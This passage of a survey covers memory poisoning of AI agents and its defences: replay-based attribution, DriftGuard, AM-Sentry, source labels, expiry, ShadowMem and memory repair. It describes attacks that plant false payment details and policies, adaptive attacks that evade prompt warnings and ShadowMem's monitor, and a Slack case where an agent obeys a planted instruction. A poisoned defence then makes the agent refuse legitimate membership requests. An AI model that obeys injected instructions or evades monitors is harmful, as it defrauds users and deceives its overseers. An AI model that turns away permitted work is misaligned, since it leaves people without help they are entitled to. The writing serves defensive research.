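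A company that wrongly blames the model may retrain or replace it while the false policy stays in memory, and the violations then return. Ahad and colleagues say this is happening at 31 organisations, citing Microsoft's investigation of "Summarize with AI" links. But those 31 companies were trying to influence other people's assistants, and the investigation doesn't show anyone retraining a model by mistake.

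### What the logs cannot settle

Ahad and colleagues also use a theorem to explain the wrong diagnosis. For any series of session logs from a sound model with a poisoned memory, a faulty model with a clean memory could produce the same series. They conclude that no audit of the model can distinguish the two cases.

Let Y(w, M) be the system's behaviour with weights w and memory M. Call the sound weights w₀ and the faulty ones w₁, and call the clean memory M₀ and the poisoned one M₁. The theorem says that there can be faulty weights for which:

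Y(w₀, M₁) = Y(w₁, M₀)

This is true if the logs contain only the system's outputs, because one can always imagine a model trained to produce them. But the proof defines a log as also including the text that each agent retrieved. It replaces the false policy with harmless filler and treats the two as indistinguishable because the classifiers rate both safe. Someone who read the logs would find a policy requiring account numbers in one and filler in the other.

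The theorem therefore does not apply to inspecting the memory directly, though direct inspection may not be enough in practice. RAGForensics, a tool that traces failures to suspicious documents, identified none of the false policies. An employee who knows the company's real policies might do better. People who were not told about the attack rated most of the documents for plausibility, but the published scoring rules are inconsistent and, taken literally, would keep the documents that readers found most worrying.

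Running the same task again with a clean memory also escapes the theorem. The sound model now behaves properly and the faulty one doesn't:

Y(w₀, M₀) ≠ Y(w₁, M₀)

The theorem covers only what an investigator can learn by watching, so it does not apply to a replay, which changes something and observes the result. It also does not apply to some audits of the model. Testing the model with an empty memory would reveal any fault in the weights, and finding none would be a reason to examine the memory.

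### Removing one memory and replaying the task

A replay without any memories shows whether memory caused the harm, but not which entry to delete. To find the entry, Ahad and colleagues first run the task three times to confirm that the harm recurs. They then test the documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often. For each test, they remove the document, run the task three more times and put the document back. They stop when removing a document prevents the harm in at least two of the three runs.

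The researchers tested this on 25 attacks and 14 harmless cases. The harm recurred in 24 of the attacks, and the method found the right document in 21 of them, with no false alarms in the harmless cases. With only 14 harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 20%. The researchers also changed the procedure and one of the test documents over six rounds, and they report the sixth, which was the first to meet all their targets. Earlier rounds found the cause in 76% to 84% of the 25 attacks, and two of those rounds produced one false alarm each.

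In the three failures, the same model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers had removed the false policy. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to medical vocabulary that had built up in memory from earlier sessions. If so, a longer attack can become harder to trace, because its effects no longer depend on the original document.

The number of runs needed depends on how many memories must be tested. With 91 documents in the store and three runs for each, the search could take up to 276 runs of the whole task. It would usually finish much sooner, since the false policies are among the most frequently retrieved. The replays also need a copy of the system in which emails and payments aren't real, or each run could repeat the damage.

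That cost may be acceptable after an incident, but not before every action an agent takes. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use replays to train a faster detector. They first pause an agent before an action, and a model rewrites one recalled memory to remove anything harmful while keeping the useful content. They then let the agent finish the task with the original memory and with the rewritten one, and record four possible differences:

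- The agent chooses a different action.
- An attack that had succeeded now fails.
- A breach of the rules no longer occurs.
- A task that had failed now succeeds.

They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. If the agent recalls four memories, a single action requires 12 altered runs. All of this happens before deployment. They then train a model with 7 billion weights to predict the four differences from the information available before the action, so no replay is needed while the agent is in use.

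One of their examples shows why the wording of a memory can mislead. An agent booking a flight recalls five memories. One is oddly worded and closely related to the request, but harmless. Another looks routine but makes the agent send the payment to an attacker's address. A detector that looks for unusual text would flag the harmless one, while a replay shows that only the routine-looking memory changes where the money goes.

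DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds to each task, compared with 8.5 seconds for a general-purpose model that inspects every recalled memory. Replaying the task directly took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard. The table compares how well DriftGuard and Claude Opus 5, given a few worked examples, identified harmful memories when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Both detection rates are measured at a 10% false-alarm rate.

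| Test | Share of recalled memories that caused harm | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% |

DriftGuard did better than the much larger model on all three, but its 10% false-alarm rate is high. On MPBench, about one alarm in five would be real. If just 10 in 10,000 recalled memories were harmful, DriftGuard would catch five or six of them and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

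Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard, a defence that makes false alarms less harmful by rewriting a flagged memory instead of deleting it. DriftGuard can therefore flag a memory on weak evidence, and the thresholds in their tests were predicted risks of between 3.3% and 9.3%. In one test, attacks using dormant memories succeeded 77.4% of the time without a defence and 3.3% with DriftGuard, while the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. But when the researchers lowered the threshold until DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything, the agents completed far fewer tasks. They also set each threshold using examples from the same benchmark, so an operator facing unfamiliar attacks might not be able to balance blocking attacks and completing tasks as well.

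Testing one memory at a time has another weakness, which gets worse the longer an attack lasts. If two recalled memories are involved in the harm, they could be fragments that work only together or copies that each work alone.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fragments, both necessary | Harm stops | Harm stops | Harm stops |
| Two copies, either sufficient | Harm continues | Harm continues | Harm stops |

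Removing one memory at a time exposes the fragments but clears both copies. Gao and colleagues have a measure that captures the difference. If Δ_A is the effect of removing A, Δ_B the effect of removing B and Δ_AB the effect of removing both, then:

Ω = Δ_A + Δ_B − Δ_AB

If a complete end to the harm counts as 1, Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the fragments and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the copies. Ω averaged 0.176 across the fragment attacks in the benchmark. Removing all the fragments together turned 88.9% of the harmful responses into clean ones, compared with 95.7% for removing a single harmful record and 92.2% for removing a dormant one.

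Yang and colleagues found that copies build up over time as an agent saves records of its own work. Testing every combination of memories would solve the problem, but the number of combinations grows from 31 for five memories to 32,767 for fifteen. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that DriftGuard's training doesn't capture interactions between memories.

They also describe MemAudit, a method for use after harm has occurred. It combines a score for each memory's influence with a graph of how consistent the memories are with one another. The graph might help find copies, since they would agree with each other. An investigator who already knows that something has gone wrong can spend longer searching.

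## Preventing and repairing lasting corruption

In this example, an assistant handles a small company's invoices. On day 0 it reads an email claiming that a supplier has a new bank account, and it saves the account number. The account belongs to an attacker. The table lists the points where a defence could act and how much of the attack it could stop at each.

| Point | Possible defences | What they can stop | Main cost |
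|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Narrow rules on what to save, confirmation by the user, warnings in the prompt | Every effect after the first session | Useful facts that the assistant fails to save |
| Storage | Source labels, expiry dates | Labels can work after any delay, and expiry ends the original entry's effects on a set date | Record-keeping, and the loss of old but true facts |
| Recall | Screening memories before they enter the context window | Effects in one session at a time | Extra computing, and true memories left out |
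| Action | Checking a payment, message or deletion before it happens | One action at a time | Delays and wrongful refusals |
| Repair | Quarantine, snapshots, rollback | Effects after discovery | Good memories lost, or work repeated |

A defence that screens entries as they are written to memory has to catch a false entry only once. A screen at recall can catch an entry it missed in an earlier session, but it has to catch the entry in every session to keep it from ever being used. If it had an independent 90% chance of catching the entry in each session, its chance of catching it in all of ten sessions would be about 35%.

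### Keeping the entry out of memory

The strictest rule would be to save only what the user types. That would stop the email from changing the supplier's details in memory, but it would also stop a genuine one from doing so. A company might compromise by letting the assistant save delivery dates from emails but not bank details. Software has to enforce the rule by checking where the text came from, because the model can't reliably tell. The rule also has to cover compaction, or the account number could enter memory as part of a summary.

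Another option is to ask the user before saving an entry. The request should come from the software and show the exact entry and its source. A question written by the model is less safe, because the conditional commands that Dash and colleagues tested use a user's "yes" to an ordinary-looking offer as permission to save something else. People who get many such requests may stop reading them, so confirmation suits rare and important entries such as payment details. If the assistant is checking email while the user is away, the entry has to wait until the user can review it.

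Developers can also warn the model in its system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on assistants that save their own memories:

- A plain warning told the model not to form memories from instructions in outside content.
- An optimised warning came from software that repeatedly rewrote the instructions to resist evasive attacks.
- Marking put tags around outside text and told the model to save nothing from inside them.
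- A combination used both marking and the plain warning.

They then developed an adaptive attack with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the write rates for false memories meant to influence conversation, first for the original attack and then for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence (original attack only) | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
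| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8%, 93.2% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 69.6%, 84.0% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6%, 90.4% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6%, 98.8% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4%, 96.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

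The optimised warning cut Kimi K2.6's write rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adaptive attack raised it to 64.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 0.4% to 25.2% according to the paper's table, although its text gives 21.8%.

On GPT-5.5, the optimised warning let through 1.2% of attempts using the original attack and the combination let through 1.8%, so a developer who tested only that attack would have preferred the warning. Against the adaptive attack, the warning let through 15.2% and the combination 2.6%. No prompt was best for every model, since marking worked well on Kimi K2.6 but left DeepSeek V4 Pro with write rates above 67%. The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the original, but an attacker can use either, so the higher of the two rates is the better measure of risk.

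Models given the plain or optimised warnings still saved what users directly asked them to save. The test didn't cover facts that users would want saved from a document, which are important for an assistant that handles invoices. A warning in the assistant's prompt also has no direct effect on a separate program that selects memories after the conversation.

### Scoring entries before saving and recalling them

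AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, evaluates each proposed entry before the agent saves it. It has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a model simply decides whether the entry is likely to be useful. At the middle level, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1: how well it can identify the source (o), how reliable the information is (r), how close the entry is to an instruction (t) and how useful it will be (u). Ordinary code then calculates a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

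U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The agent saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

The false account number could easily pass AM-Sentry. An untrusted email has a source score of 0.2, and contact information has an instruction score (t) of 0.1, so V = 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. If the model rates the number as essential (u = 1), U is 0.6 even with no trust in the information. An instruction from the same sender to copy every invoice to an outside address would have t = 1 and V = 0.8, and AM-Sentry would reject it.

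This weakness may help explain the middle level's modest results. Torres and colleagues found that at least 70% of the false memories in their harder attacks, which used plausible facts and polite requests, still got through with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects outright any entry that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model looks for signs that planted text has manipulated the first. This level let through an average of 15% of the false memories with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the checklist's precise format.

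AM-Sentry can also screen memories at recall. A model compares each memory with the user's request and removes those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With the strictest level and the screen together, the average attack success rate was below 12% on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. Without a defence, recalled false memories took effect about 60% of the time.

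The defence reduced usefulness only slightly in a simulated working week. For one memory design, A-MEM, the strictest level or the screen lowered answer quality by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models. Llama also discarded many genuine memories at the lowest level. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could try to make an instruction look like a contact detail.

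### Labels that stay with the memory

AM-Sentry relies on a model to judge both content and source. Information-flow control uses ordinary software to track the source, so a convincing email can't argue its way past the check. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The software labels each text as it arrives. The user's messages are trusted, and the email is untrusted.
2. When the assistant combines several pieces of information, the result gets the lowest label among them. If L is 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, a result z based on x and y has L(z) = min(L(x), L(y)).
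3. Before a payment, the software checks the label on the account number. If the rules allow payments only to accounts from a trusted source, it blocks the payment or asks the user.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry out the task. The other extracts values, such as an account number, from outside text and can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks the security rules before each tool call. Outside text can still supply a false value, but it can't add a step to the program.

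FIDES, by Costa and colleagues (2025), labels data for trustworthiness and confidentiality. It checks the labels before tool calls and can replace untrusted text with a placeholder, so the main model never reads it. According to Ahad and colleagues, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo.

These labels exist in the software that runs the current task. When the assistant saves the account number, a typical memory store keeps the text and the numbers used for similarity search, but not the label. When the assistant retrieves the account number from memory three weeks later, the software has no record that it came from a stranger's email. When Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES with their false company policies, it lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

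The paper's own system, MP-IFC, writes the label into the database record along with the text and restores it at recall. It blocked 107 of the 110 attacks and needed only two code changes. A-MemGuard, which was tested for comparison, looks for suspicious entries by checking them against other memories. It missed half of the attacks and blocked 80% of genuine compliance documents.

The comparison with FIDES is a little unfair, because Costa and colleagues designed FIDES for single sessions and Ahad and colleagues tested MP-IFC on their own attack. With MP-IFC, the company also still has to decide which documents to label as trusted, because the false policies arrived through the same upload route as genuine ones.

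Summaries and other derived entries must also inherit the labels. Under the minimum rule, one untrusted sentence makes a whole summary untrusted. If the assistant summarises many emails, most of its memory could eventually carry that label, and the user would face constant requests for approval. Splitting memory into smaller entries, with sources kept separate, would reduce the problem.

### Expiry dates

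An expiry date on memories limits how long an attack can last, even if nobody detects it. In the earlier timeline, the false memory entered on day 30 and had effects from day 51 to day 80. A 14-day limit would have removed it on day 44, before it had any effect. A 30-day limit would have removed it on day 60, so it could have had effects for nine days.

Expiry works only if copies inherit the original's expiry date. If the assistant made a summary on day 51 and the summary got its own 30-day limit, the false information could last until day 81. Expiry also removes true information, and a user who mentioned a food allergy two years ago still expects the assistant to remember it. A sensible compromise is to make unverified outside claims expire soon and keep what the user has confirmed.

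### Checking an action before it happens

Even if the false account number reaches the context window, the company can still stop the payment if it requires a person to confirm any change of bank details by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file. This check works after any delay because it doesn't depend on the assistant's memory.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, automated this kind of check with ShadowMem. A small model keeps separate notes on anything relevant to security and judges each proposed action against them. At step t:

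m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

d_t = J(a_t, m_t)

M updates the notes m using the previous step s, and J outputs a decision d that approves or rejects the proposed action a. In one example, an agent finds a strategy document, looks up an outside contact and prepares to email him the document. Each step is routine by itself. ShadowMem records that the document is confidential and that the contact works elsewhere, then blocks the email.

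ShadowMem reduced the success rate from 100% to 8.3% for attacks that use chains of harmless-looking tool calls. The agent still completed 94.4% of its ordinary tasks, and the defence used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. The test was small, and the percentages are consistent with 24 attacks, of which two would have succeeded. Without training, the same design blocked every attack but also every ordinary task.

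In a separate test of indirect prompt injection on three models, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points, and repeated injections never succeeded. The most successful adaptive attack on the tool-chain version worked 25.0% of the time. The attacker could read ShadowMem's notes and wrote an innocent explanation for each fact before ShadowMem recorded it.

The researchers exclude memory poisoning from their scope, and ShadowMem's notes start empty with each task. In the invoice example, ShadowMem would receive a user's request to pay a supplier and a record of the assistant using the account number on file. A source label saved with the memory would provide the missing warning.

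### Cleaning up after a false entry

Suppose all these defences fail and the company discovers the fraud on day 30. By then, the assistant has saved 40 entries since the email arrived. Four of them contain the false account number:

- Entry A, from day 0, is the original.
- Entry B, from day 10, records a payment to the account.
- Entry C, from day 14, is a supplier profile that combines A with the supplier's genuine delivery days.
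- Entry D, from day 20, is a procedure for paying the supplier, based on C.

The other 36 are unrelated and correct. The company could repair the memory in three ways.

| Repair | False entries still active | Good entries lost | What happens to the delivery days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 3 | 0 | They stay in C, next to the false number |
| Restore the snapshot from before day 0 | 0 | 36 | The profile disappears |
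| Withdraw A, B, C and D, then rebuild C and D | 0 | 0 | They return in a corrected profile |

Deleting A is not enough, because the assistant can still find the number in the three descendants. Restoring the snapshot, a dated copy of the whole memory, removes everything saved since, including what the user told the assistant yesterday. It also works only if the snapshot was taken before the false number was saved. If the company keeps snapshots for only 14 days, every one it has on day 30 contains the false number.

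The targeted repair preserves the most but requires a record of which entries came from which other entries. None of the three repairs recovers the money the assistant paid on day 10.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing systems handle descendant entries. They deleted or corrected source entries, or changed the tools the entries depended on. They did not test attacks, but the clean-up problem is the same. Six memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available.

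The researchers' own method first withdraws every affected entry, so that the agent can't use one during the repair. It then chooses which descendants to rebuild. Let x_i be 1 if it rebuilds entry i and 0 if not, w_i the value of the rebuilt entry, c_i the cost and λ the weight given to cost. The method chooses the x_i that maximise:

Σ w_i x_i − λ Σ c_i x_i, with x_i ≤ x_j whenever entry i depends on entry j

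Under this condition, the payment procedure D can return only if the supplier profile C does. Each rebuilt entry must also pass a check before the agent can use it.

When the records of where entries came from were complete, the method left none of the affected entries available. This is true by design, and permanently withdrawing everything would achieve the same, so the share of entries restored is more informative. After deletions, the method restored 22.4% of the candidates for rebuilding in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. After corrections, which replace the faulty source, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%. The company would therefore do better to give the assistant the supplier's real account number than only to delete the false one.

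### Whether a repair lasts

A repair should correct the current answer and prevent the same error next time. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests both on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. The faulty memories included poisoned entries, outdated entries, entries belonging to another user and bad summaries. Every method received a list of the faulty entries, so the test covers only repair after diagnosis.

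Their targeted rollback finds everything that depended on a faulty entry, keeps conclusions that have independent support, and repeats only the steps needed for a new answer. The table compares it with four alternatives. The last column, calculated from the previous two columns, is the share of all cases in which the answer was right after the repair and still right in a fresh session.

| Method | Good memories kept | Model calls per case | Right after repair | Of those, wrong again later | Right both times |
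|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all recalled memories | 78.9% | 4.1 | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Reset the whole memory | 0% | 4.0 | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Let a model plan the repair | 100% | 9.8 | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Targeted rollback | 100% | 5.7 | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Targeted rollback, repeating nearly every step | 100% | 24.0 | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

Among the methods in the table, targeted rollback gave the most correct answers at first, but model-planned repair did slightly better over both sessions. Repeating nearly every step did best of all, with about four times as many model calls. The extra calls may well be worthwhile for a payment system.

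Outdated entries caused most of the relapses. Judging from the percentages, they caused 25 of the 34 relapses after targeted rollback, and the relapse rate for the other three kinds of fault was about 9%. A relapse can also happen without the false information returning. Resetting the memory leaves no faulty entries, yet 19.7% of the answers that were right after a reset were wrong the next time, perhaps because the agent lacked information it needed.

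The test is weak evidence on how well the method cleans up memories derived from corrupted ones. Of the 143 derived memories it examined, 141 had independent support, and it quarantined none. Its standard for support is also lenient, because a memory needs only one source that nobody has diagnosed as faulty. If an investigator found one copy of the false account number but missed another, the missed copy could keep the payment procedure in use.

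### Quarantine and version histories

Quarantine makes an entry unavailable to the agent but keeps it for investigators. In the invoice example, the company would want to keep the false entry and its source as evidence while it contacts the bank. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that handles each kind of descendant differently. It revokes beliefs, and it quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them. It calls for a compensating step for reversible actions and records irreversible ones as permanent effects.

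A version history also reduces the need for full snapshots. *MoM* (2026) gives each version of a memory a status, a period of validity and links to its evidence. When someone revokes an entry, a marker called a tombstone records the revocation. An investigator can see which account number the assistant was using on a given day, and restore an earlier version of the supplier's details without changing the other 36 entries.

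Both approaches depend on complete records. If the assistant copied the account number into a summary without recording the source, the repair won't find the summary. The search system also has to act on an entry's status, such as whether it has been revoked. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems in which none enforced revocation in every case. Two ranked the revoked entry above its replacement in their results, though one of them, Mem0, did so only when the testers overrode its default filter.

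### Repairing a poisoned model

The developer of a poisoned model can restore weights saved before the poisoned training, if any exist, or remove the poison from the data and retrain. Restoring old weights, like restoring an old memory snapshot, loses everything useful the model has learned since. Retraining a large model is expensive.

A company using an AI assistant may find a poisoned model easier to replace than a poisoned memory. The company can switch to another developer's model without knowing the trigger or finding the documents that poisoned the old one. The new model will have much the same general abilities, but no other company can replace the assistant's record of this company's suppliers, customers and habits.

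The two kinds of repair can overlap. Some agents use stored records to train small sets of additional weights for particular skills. Zhao and colleagues include these skills among the descendants of a faulty entry. Repairing such a skill means training it to forget the faulty records while keeping the rest of what it learned.

### When a defence learns the wrong lesson

Some defences have their own long-term memory. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) examines an agent's actions, writes a security rule after each harmful episode and applies the rule in later sessions. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) showed that an attacker can use this process to make an agent refuse legitimate work.

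An agent running on Nvidia's Nemotron read material on the chat service Slack that contained a planted instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent followed the instruction. SED correctly classified the episode as harmful, but it could then write a rule against all membership changes, even though only requests from untrusted text were dangerous.

After one such episode, the agent's success on legitimate requests to add or invite people fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. At least one request failed in each of the ten runs. The agent still completed every unrelated task, and the original prompt injection failed in all 60 further attempts. A company that measured only blocked attacks would miss the failures on legitimate requests.

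The rule stayed in memory during later harmless use. Success on legitimate requests recovered to only about 60–65%, and requests to add several people at once still caused problems. SED also sometimes mistook legitimate behaviour, such as adding a colleague to a channel, for an attack, so it could learn an excessive rule even without an attacker.

Two changes helped the agent complete more legitimate requests after the poisoning. In a separate set of runs, it completed 52% with neither change. Showing SED a similar but legitimate request when it wrote the rule raised this to 82%. Testing each new rule on eight automatically generated legitimate requests, and narrowing it if it blocked them, raised it to 88%. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the legitimate example helped more than the automatic test, with completion rates of 72% and 60%, compared with 44% for neither. The agent still refused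 some legitimate requests even when the rule was correct, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

The attack depends on the agent obeying the first injection. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never obeyed it in these tests, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all five failed, including fake evidence of harm and attempts to bury a useful rule under other memories. Their main results cover one defence and five legitimate tasks, so other self-updating defences may behave differently.

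### Published guidance and available controls

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its top ten risks for agentic applications. Its recommendations cover most of the stages in the invoice example and include checking new entries before saving them, keeping different users' memories separate, recording sources, expiring unverified entries, and keeping snapshots for rollback. OWASP also advises against automatically saving an agent's own output as trusted memory. Following this advice would limit the build-up of copies.

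MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists AI agent context poisoning as technique AML.T0080. It recommends "memory hardening", which means setting trust boundaries and secure procedures for what an agent stores and retrieves.

Vendors give users simpler controls. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users turn memory off or start a temporary chat that adds nothing to it. ChatGPT also let them view and delete individual saved memories, but OpenAI told users to delete the original chat as well if they wanted to remove something completely. OpenClaw stores its memory in ordinary text files, so a technically minded user can keep a version history and restore an earlier copy.

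A list of saved memories helps only if the user checks it and recognises the false entry. A made-up preference for a soft drink might stand out, but few people would spot a wrong digit in a supplier's account number.
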